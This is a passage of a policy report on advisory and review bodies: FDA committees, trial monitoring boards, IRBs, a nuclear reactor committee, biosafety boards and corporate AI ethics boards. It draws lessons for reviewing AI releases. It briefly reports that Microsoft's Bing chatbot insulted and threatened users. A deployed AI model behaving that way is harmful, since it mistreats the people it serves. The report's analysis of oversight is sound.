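An advisory committee has no influence if nobody consults it. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of new drugs that a committee reviewed before approval fell from more than half to 6 percent. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, takes the results of Daval and colleagues as a sign that the agency protects its reputation by avoiding its advisers before controversial reversals. But meeting counts can't establish a motive, and the original study also mentions the cost of meetings and the pandemic.

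The decline became much steeper in 2025. The FDA held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024, and the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to run them (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). No committee discussed a drug application between July 2025 and the end of April 2026 (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*).

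In 2025, the FDA went against three of the seven advisory committee votes that analysts counted, compared with 16 percent of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to prove that the rate changed. If it had stayed at 16 percent, the chance of three or more disagreements would still be about 9 percent.

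Committee membership also became political. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. In the same period, the health secretary replaced all of another agency's vaccine advisers. The FDA also held "expert panels" on subjects that interested its leaders, and many panelists had similar views.

The FDA resumed committee meetings on drug applications at the end of April 2026, while Marty Makary was still commissioner, and scheduled several more after he resigned in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, but the committee that reviewed RP1 had only four standing members in July, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. In September the FDA (2026) started a national recruitment drive and called its committees a "cornerstone" of its work. Diamantas also resigned,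 effective December 4, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) identifies Sara Brenner as the next acting head. The committees' formal role was advisory throughout, but the agency's leaders changed in whether they wanted advice.

### Data monitoring committees and stopping rules

In many clinical trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug, because knowing could change how they behave or what they report. A data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician with no other part in the trial, checks whether the drug is killing people. It looks at interim results that show how patients on each treatment are doing, which the sponsor's own team normally doesn't see. The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor decides.

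Checking a trial's results repeatedly before it ends raises the chance of a false positive. In a single test, researchers usually treat the difference between two groups as significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. A drug with no effect passes that threshold by luck 5 percent of the time. If a committee checks the results five times and stops the trial whenever the difference passes the threshold, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent.

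A stopping rule fixed in advance solves this by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, published in 1979, sets the boundary at look k of five equally spaced looks at

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

which keeps the overall chance of a false result at 5 percent:

| Look | Share of data collected | Stop if z exceeds | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
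| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.0413 |

In an invented trial that plans to enroll 1,000 patients in each group, the committee has results for 600 in each at the third look. In the control group 90 have died, or 15 percent, and in the treatment group 66 have died, or 11 percent. The difference is 4 percentage points and its standard error is about 1.94 points, so z is 2.06. This would be significant in an ordinary test, but it is below the boundary of 2.63 for this look, so the committee lets the trial continue.

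Committees treat these boundaries as strong guidance but also use judgment, especially about harm. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs that doctors were already prescribing for irregular heartbeats, and the US government institute sponsoring the trial agreed. In the published results, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

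There is little systematic evidence on how often sponsors follow such advice. Recommendations are usually confidential unless a trial stops, so most public cases are dramatic ones in which the sponsor complied. AstraZeneca, for example, recently ended a prostate cancer trial after an outside data board found that the trial was likely to fail. Sponsors have good reasons to comply, since doctors may refuse to enroll patients if they learn that a sponsor ignored a warning, and the FDA will eventually examine the data.

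A monitoring committee can also catch a sponsor that reports results selectively. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen newer data, complained to the company and to US officials, who made the concern public. Within days, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 percent. The change was small, but people who had only the press release could not have known to ask for it.

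### Institutional review boards and a fake medical device

Institutional review boards judge a study before it starts. They check that researchers minimize the risks to participants, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that people can give informed consent. A board may approve a study, reject it or require changes. Many boards belong to universities or hospitals, and others are independent businesses that charge for reviews.

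The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested three independent boards with a fictitious device for healing wounds after surgery (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). The investigators invented a company, a researcher's résumé and a medical license, and made the device resemble the FDA's published examples of high-risk products. Two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after small edits.

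The approving board accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device. A search of the agency's public database would have found no clearance. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's fake credentials.

The GAO also created a fake review board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The health department registered the board online without checking it. Three department employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications from research organizations every month.

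Three boards are too few to estimate how often such a trick would work, and the GAO chose boards that required little initial paperwork. But the test does show that a legal veto does little when reviewers don't check what they read, and that a company able to choose its reviewer can look for a lenient one. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that after the test was exposed, the approving board, Coast IRB, agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and soon closed.

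In 2023 the GAO found that federal agencies inspected relatively few of the country's roughly 2,300 review boards. It also found that the government had no established way to measure whether a board protects the people in the studies it reviews, and it recommended that the health department work on one.

### The cost of excessive caution

Critics argue that these boards do more harm by delaying useful research than by approving dangerous studies. Some of their evidence is strong. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported on submitting one low-risk observational study for approval at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval times ranged from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286, and the paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time. The study was the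 same everywhere, so differences in risk can't explain much of this variation.

Delaying research on a treatment that works can lead to deaths. In the mid-2000s, intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, which included basic steps such as washing hands. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two thirds. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project was research on people and lacked proper review and consent, which halted data collection. They let it resume early the next year after public criticism.

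Critics also have a convincing explanation for why boards err this way. Investigators and lawyers will question a board if a participant dies in a study it approved, but when patients die because a treatment arrived a year late, nobody can say which of them the board might have saved. A 2018 revision of the federal rules addressed part of the problem by requiring most federally funded studies with several American sites to use a single board.

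The GAO's test complicates the critics' case, because the same system that spent 798 days on a harmless study also approved a fictitious device. Shortening every review would reduce delays but might let more bad proposals through. A better reform would match the depth of review to the risk. AI committees will need to do this too, since holding back a model that helps doctors diagnose illness harms patients, even if no one can identify them.

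### What carries over to AI releases

The FDA's 88 percent agreement rate is a poor guide to how an AI company would treat its committee. The FDA doesn't profit from the drugs it approves, and it can legally keep a drug off the market. An AI developer sells the product its committee reviews. A data monitoring committee is a closer comparison, because it often advises a company with a lot of money at stake. The model charter in the previous section borrows two features from data monitoring committees, access to raw results and a stopping rule fixed in advance.

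The problem of repeated looks also applies to AI testing. A developer might test successive versions of a model against a safety threshold and release the first one that passes. If the test is noisy, a version may pass by luck, and this becomes more likely as the company tests more versions. A committee should therefore see every attempt, and could require a fresh test of the final version.

Regulators could also copy the GAO's method by sending a committee a fictitious release file with a serious flaw, such as a safety test that never ran, and seeing whether anyone notices. This would be an easy way to check for the weakness that the fake device exposed.

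The hardest part of a medical trial to copy for AI is the endpoint, the outcome that the trial counts. The heart trial could count deaths in two randomly assigned groups, and everyone agreed that fewer deaths were better. Most of the AI harms that worry reviewers have no equivalent measure. A catastrophe may be too rare to appear in any test, there is no world without the model to serve as a control group, and people disagree about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against ordinary benefits.

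Reviewers instead rely on substitutes, such as how well a model finds security flaws or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Medicine's experience with substitutes is discouraging. The heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors expected would save lives, but more patients died. With aducanumab, the FDA turned to a substitute after its committee had rejected the evidence that the drug helped patients. An AI committee can prevent this kind of switch by getting the company to commit to its tests in advance, but it would still have to decide how much danger a given score represents, with far less data on actual harm than the heart trial had.

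## What did review bodies achieve in nuclear power and biology?

Drug committees have trial results to review, but the reactor experts who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the 1950s often had to judge designs that nobody had built. Their committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, dates from 1953, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. In May 1956 the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told Congress that reactors could stay safe through careful design, operation and maintenance, and "a good deal of luck".

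The US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984) describes the commission's long effort to protect the public without holding back the industry.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a consortium led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, Fermi 1, would be a fast breeder, which produces plutonium fuel at least as quickly as it uses uranium. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. A few weeks before the application, the core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test.

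In June the committee told the AEC there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. It had no evidence that the design was unsafe, but it wanted more experiments and doubted that the company could finish them on schedule. Members disagreed about how much the experiments would settle. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on the design, put his confidence at about 95 percent and that of some colleagues as low as 50. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view and leave the AEC to decide how much risk was acceptable.

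By then the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been invited to the August 8 groundbreaking, and he told a House subcommittee that he would attend. The day after Strauss spoke, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee while asking for more research money. Murray also alerted Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee on atomic energy. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the letter. It sent Anderson a copy but asked him to keep it confidential, and his staff sent it back.

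In July the company promised many of the experiments the committee wanted. On August 1 the commissioners voted 3 to 1, with Murray opposed, to let the company build the reactor but not yet operate it. They declined Murray's request to tell the press that the vote was split.

Although this looks like an override, McCullough wrote to his members that the AEC had "not gone against the advice of the Committee", since it had tied the project to further research. The committee had not told the AEC in its letter to refuse a construction permit. Its advice did lead the company to take on experiments that it had not offered before. But the company could now spend millions of dollars at a site that the committee doubted.

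### How the committee got its legal powers

An unrelated bill gave Anderson a chance to change the system. The nuclear industry wanted the government to cover damages from a major accident beyond what private insurers would pay, and General Electric said it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois without such protection. The AEC also wanted the bill. Anderson added amendments that established the committee by law, required it to review every power reactor application, and made its reports public.

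AEC officials objected that members would be less candid if they wrote for publication. Most of the committee's members had also opposed releasing their reports routinely. But the AEC accepted the amendments to get the insurance, and the Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. By November the committee was reporting under the act, as in its letter *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio.

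Representative Chet Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license any reactor that the committee opposed, but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. The Fermi dispute therefore led to a permanent committee that could state its views publicly but could not block a license.

### The lawsuit and the accident

Several unions challenged the permit. *Atomic Energy Law*, a law review note, recounts that the AEC upheld its own decision in 1959 and that an appeals court then set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by seven votes to two in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians*. The Court held that the AEC could wait until the operating license stage to make a definitive finding on safety.

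The court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, so its ruling is not evidence for or against the committee's judgment. Construction had continued during the lawsuit, and Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company has invested millions, the momentum is on its side. His point applies to any approval granted in stages.

The committee later reviewed the finished plant, and its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) covered an application to run the plant at very low power. On October 5, 1966, some of the fuel melted after a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium. Nobody was hurt, and the public received no dangerous dose of radiation. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

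The committee's main worries in 1956 were that the core might become more reactive as it heated up, and that melted fuel might collect and restart the chain reaction. Neither caused the accident, so the accident did not prove the committee right. The committee had also changed its position by then. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) notes that it had earlier reviewed and approved the plant's operation.

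The accident fits better with a 1956 letter in which Brooks warned that new technologies always surprise their designers, often through "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that the best protection was to build a prototype first. Still, one accident is weak evidence of whether the AEC took an unreasonable risk. In 1957, experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major radiation release from a reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

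### The committee after Fermi

The committee's later record is better evidence of its value. In 1966 it pressed the AEC on whether the buildings around large new reactors would hold if a core melted. The AEC set up a task force, and regulators began to rely more on emergency cooling systems. In March 2020 the committee identified a possible flaw in a small reactor designed by the company NuScale. During an emergency, water that had lost its boron, which absorbs neutrons, could flow back into the core and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the committee supported approving it that summer.

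In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the law. He also directed the committee to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (White House, 2025). The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

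In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule to carry out the cuts. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the committee will no longer automatically review license renewals, 85 of which are coming up. The committee will also need the commission's approval to start its own general studies. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, called the rule "reflective of our mission" (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, Newsroom America, 2026). His support is some evidence in the rule's favor, but the commission appoints the committee's members.

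Another new NRC rule makes it easier for companies to rely on earlier safety authorizations by the Energy Department or the Department of War. These changes give the committee fewer chances to object, although its opinions have the same legal weight as before.

### Did nuclear review become too slow?

Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) summarizes the administration's case that the United States has built too few reactors. The government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. Executive Order 14300 blames long reviews and the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants, which give the agency little reason to hurry. If nuclear plants would have replaced coal, the delays also cost lives through air pollution. In the year after the order, the NRC issued its first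 construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and completed one license renewal in under 12 months.

Critics of the cuts reply that the committee is the wrong target. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had just added members and expertise to deal with new kinds of reactors. Licensing also can't explain all of the industry's delays. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licenses in 2012 but weren't completed until 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, partly because of construction problems.

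The estimated savings are also small. According to Gayed, dropping the committee's review would save 87.5 hours of work per renewal, about two weeks for one person, or roughly 7,400 hours for all 85 plants. A better argument for dropping it is that each review adds months of waiting, which can cost a company far more than the reviewers' time.

It seems reasonable to stop reviewing every renewal automatically, since most involve familiar designs with decades of operating experience. The limit on self-initiated studies is harder to defend, because a committee that can examine only what its agency sends it is less likely to notice problems the agency has missed or would rather avoid.

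The reactor committee has at least survived. *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees. The president could shrink the reactor committee only to the minimum that Congress had set. But Congress can lower that minimum, and Democrats have objected to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

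### Gene research and the power of grants

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers generally complied, although no law required it.

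The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

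The committee turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required some researchers to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also banned some experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Local biosafety committees handled routine work, and the national committee advised NIH on harder cases.

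The committee could only advise, but NIH could withdraw money from researchers and institutions that broke the rules. For a university laboratory that depended on NIH funding, this threat worked much like a legal penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients in Israel and Italy experimental gene therapy without his university's approval. He lost federal grants as a result.

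Companies that took no NIH money faced no federal penalty for ignoring the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to private laboratories but passed none of them. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, and some did, wanting to avoid lawsuits and stricter laws. Eli Lilly, for instance, sought approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in large volumes. A few places had binding rules of their own, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizens' board had reviewed the research.

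NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed the committee's review. There were good scientific reasons for this: the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus almost never infected mice. Self-interest also played a part, since scientists wanted less paperwork and worried about foreign competition. Even so, the experiments had tested some of the original fears directly. The lack of accidents is weaker evidence that the research was safe, because the precautions may have prevented them.

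The committee then took on gene therapy. It reviewed the first approved treatment, which began in 1990, and discussed proposals in public. In 1997 NIH gave up the power to approve individual trials, since the FDA also had to authorize them, but the committee continued to discuss unusual ones. Two years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly told it about only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The committee had been advising on these treatments without most of the safety data it should have received.

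In 2019 NIH ended the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's review of gene therapy trials and replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging technologies more generally. Officials argued that the FDA and local boards already did the same work. That was largely true of the safety checks, but the FDA keeps much of an application confidential, so the public lost a place to hear experts discuss new trials before they began.

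### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created in 2004, advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. Its hardest case, in 2011, involved papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature* by teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. The teams, both of which had NIH funding, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

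In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It had never asked for such a cut before. The journals were free to refuse, but they held the papers while the government looked for a way to share the full versions with researchers who needed them. In January leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

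The board reversed itself in March 2012. After reading revised versions, it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets infected through the air than many had assumed. They also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The government had found no practical way to share the details with only some scientists. Both papers appeared within three months.

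Reviewers should change their minds when new evidence warrants it, but one board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favor publication. As with the FDA's committees, the agency seeking advice also controlled the agenda. The board mainly delayed publication by several months.

The board also came in after researchers had made the viruses, too late to influence anything except who learned how to make them. The Dutch government used a stronger tool, requiring Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one.

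### Rules on dangerous pathogens since 2012

The US government later tried to move the review to an earlier stage. From 2012, federal agencies had to check the research they funded for certain risky experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review such projects before funding them.

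The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because it saw only what the funding agencies sent it. For example, NIH staff decided that coronavirus research in Wuhan, funded through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, did not meet the criteria for review, so the panel never examined it. A broader policy, issued in 2024 and due to take effect in May 2025, gave researchers and their institutions more responsibility for identifying risky work.

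The day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. He also ordered a replacement for the policy within 120 days and a plan for research conducted without federal funding within 180. Institutions that break the new terms can lose access to federal grants for up to five years. The White House missed the deadline for the replacement policy, which left researchers with a pause but no detailed rules on exactly what it covered.

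### Law, publicity, money and private firms

| | Legal basis | Publicity | Control of money | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor committee | Act of Congress since 1957 | Public reports | None, but the regulator can refuse a license | Covered, because every commercial reactor needs a license |
| Recombinant DNA committee | NIH policy | Public meetings | NIH could withdraw grants | Voluntary |
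| Biosecurity board | Advisory charter | Public recommendations on confidential papers | The government could withhold future grants | Mostly outside its reach |

None of these bodies had a veto, so their influence depended on what the government could do with their advice. The most important difference for AI is in the last column. Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so a rule tied to research grants would not cover them, just as NIH's rules did not cover biotechnology companies. A licensing law would apply to them whether or not they wanted government money.

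Establishing a review committee by law does more to keep it in existence than to keep it useful. NIH could end its own committee's reviews by changing a policy, while the reactor committee, which is required by statute, has outlasted the agency that created it. But if the statute requires only a few reviews, a hostile administration can cut all the others.

Publicity mattered most when someone outside the agency could act on it. Murray's disclosure led to a new law because Anderson could amend a bill the AEC badly wanted. An AI committee's published objection would likewise have more effect if a legislature or regulator were ready to respond.

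The flu case is the closest match to an open-weight release. A committee that first sees a model when the weights are ready to publish will, like the biosecurity board, be able to discuss only the release, because the risky work will already be done.

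## How have technology companies' own review boards fared?

Most technology companies with a review board set it up voluntarily, so they also decided what it could do and how long it would last. The builder of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, can't avoid review because the reactor needs a license.

| Body | Task | Formal power | Decision that tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Discuss hard questions about AI | Advice | Google's choice of members | Google closed it after nine days |
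| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | Scrutinize a health technology business | Access and publication | Move of the business to Google | DeepMind ended the panel |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Review policing products | Advice | Taser drones for schools | Nine of 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | Review advanced models before release | Approval | Test of GPT-4 in India | Microsoft ran the test without approval |
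| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Review decisions about posts and advise on policy | Binding only on single posts | New content rules in January 2025 | Meta changed the rules without it |

### Google's council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had no power over products. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

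Within a week, one member had declined the invitation and Google employees had started a petition against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The petition targeted Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many employees opposed her positions on transgender rights and immigration. On April 4 Google ended the council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

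The council never met, so its failure is not evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. It does show the risk of announcing members before anyone outside management has had a chance to question them. Asking for public comments on a list of candidates might have exposed the dispute earlier, but it might also have produced a council whose members all had similar views. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, later relied on an internal council that recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model.

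### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, gave outside reviewers much more freedom. It appointed nine, all unpaid, when it started a health business in 2016. Although DeepMind specialized in AI, the business's main product, Streams, did not use it. Streams was a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage.

In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its unusual terms. Members signed no confidentiality agreements and could investigate whatever they liked. They had £50,000 a year for staff and outside experts, whom they could hire without the company's approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year, and they had no power to stop a project.

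DeepMind's review panel hired a security firm, which found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity in the company's systems. The panel published the findings and also paid for a legal opinion on the most controversial issue, the sharing of patient records. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital group, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test its Streams app. The panel's lawyers concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital group's behalf, so the hospital group was legally responsible for any breach. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital group had broken the law.

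Some critics thought the panel was too lenient. It had called for a way to test software without compromising patients' confidentiality. The medical privacy campaign group medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and that DeepMind hadn't used any of them.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) said that DeepMind had started fixing the security weaknesses and had greatly expanded its work with patients. DeepMind had also replaced a yes-or-no button in Streams that the panel's experts considered ambiguous. These changes made the product somewhat safer, but none of them stopped a deployment.

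The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind Health to break its promises. It recommended finding a way to make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Five months later, in November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind ended the panel, which it considered too focused on the UK for an international business. That was a reason to redesign the panel, but Google didn't set up an equivalent one.

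The panel's former chair, Julian Huppert, called its record a "mixed bag" in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*. He noted that, without confidentiality agreements, DeepMind Health could tell the reviewers about its own work but not about matters at Alphabet that required such agreements. Those may have included the reorganization that ended the panel. A future panel could perhaps accept narrow confidentiality terms for business plans while keeping the right to publish its objections.

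### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and is the leading supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Its AI ethics board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

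The timing of Axon's decision to avoid face recognition suggests that its board mattered. Axon made the decision a year before Amazon, IBM and Microsoft restricted sales of the technology to the police, which they did after protests had made such sales much more controversial. Still, Axon might have avoided face recognition without the board, since the technology worked badly. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, mentioned both ethical concerns and technical limits at the time, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

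The board then spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot, in which police would use a drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan, in which Axon would station drones in schools and other public places and AI-powered surveillance would activate them.

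Accounts differ on whether Axon consulted its AI ethics board, partly because there were two plans, a pilot and a plan for schools. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that they had reviewed the pilot, knowing that Axon might reject their advice, and had started work on a public report and on conditions for the pilot in case it went ahead. They wrote that Axon "bypassed" its commitment to consult them about the school plan. They had heard about the announcement early enough to plead with Axon to hold back, but nobody had asked them to review the plan.

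The nine resigned on June 6, and Axon paused the project. Smith had argued that the public needed to discuss the idea. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, replied that this was "just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). The resignations probably achieved more than the vote had, though Axon also faced a lot of outside criticism.

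But the members who left could no longer influence Axon from inside. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its own executives. The council reviewed a limited number of products each year. Its reports weren't on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the site. In July 2023 Axon bought a company that makes drones for the military. That September it was still exploring Taser drones, though it had none for sale.

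Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on the body cameras of about 50 officers, according to an Associated Press story in the Sentinel Colorado. The cameras looked for about 7,000 people on police watch lists. Smith described the trial as early research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the tests behind that claim. Better technology is a good reason to reconsider a committee's advice, but the people who gave that advice were no longer on Axon's committee to check the evidence.

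Outside oversight of the trial was also unclear. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for it, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*.

### Microsoft's reviews and the test in India

Microsoft employees must report an AI project internally if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI then reviews the project and may require changes. Microsoft counted more than 900 such reports from 2019 to 2023, about 300 of them in 2023. Those totals don't show how many projects the reviewers stopped.

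An early version of this process led to at least one known refusal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2019 that the company had declined to supply face recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras because it had concluded that the software would misidentify women and minorities too often. Microsoft agreed to supply the technology to a prison, where it considered the risks smaller.

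Microsoft also shared a safety board with its partner OpenAI that was supposed to approve the most advanced models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, but confirmed it after the article appeared. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the test.

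Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. Within days it limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had insulted and threatened some users.

This case is the closest of the five to a decision about releasing a frontier model. The board had the power to approve releases, but Microsoft started the test without asking it. Public accounts don't make clear whether employees ignored the rule or thought that a small test didn't count as a release. The model charter described earlier would prevent that misunderstanding because it requires review before outside customers get access. Preventing employees from ignoring the rule requires a technical barrier, such as a system that blocks public access to a new model until the board has recorded its approval.

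### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the most elaborate protections of any company's review board. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022 to the trust that funds the board, and can't take the money back. The trust, whose trustees Meta chose, owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and contracts with the board's members.

The board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and rules on a few dozen. When it rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta must normally comply within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond to these recommendations, usually within 60 days, but it can reject them.

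In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video as ordered but refused to suspend the accounts.

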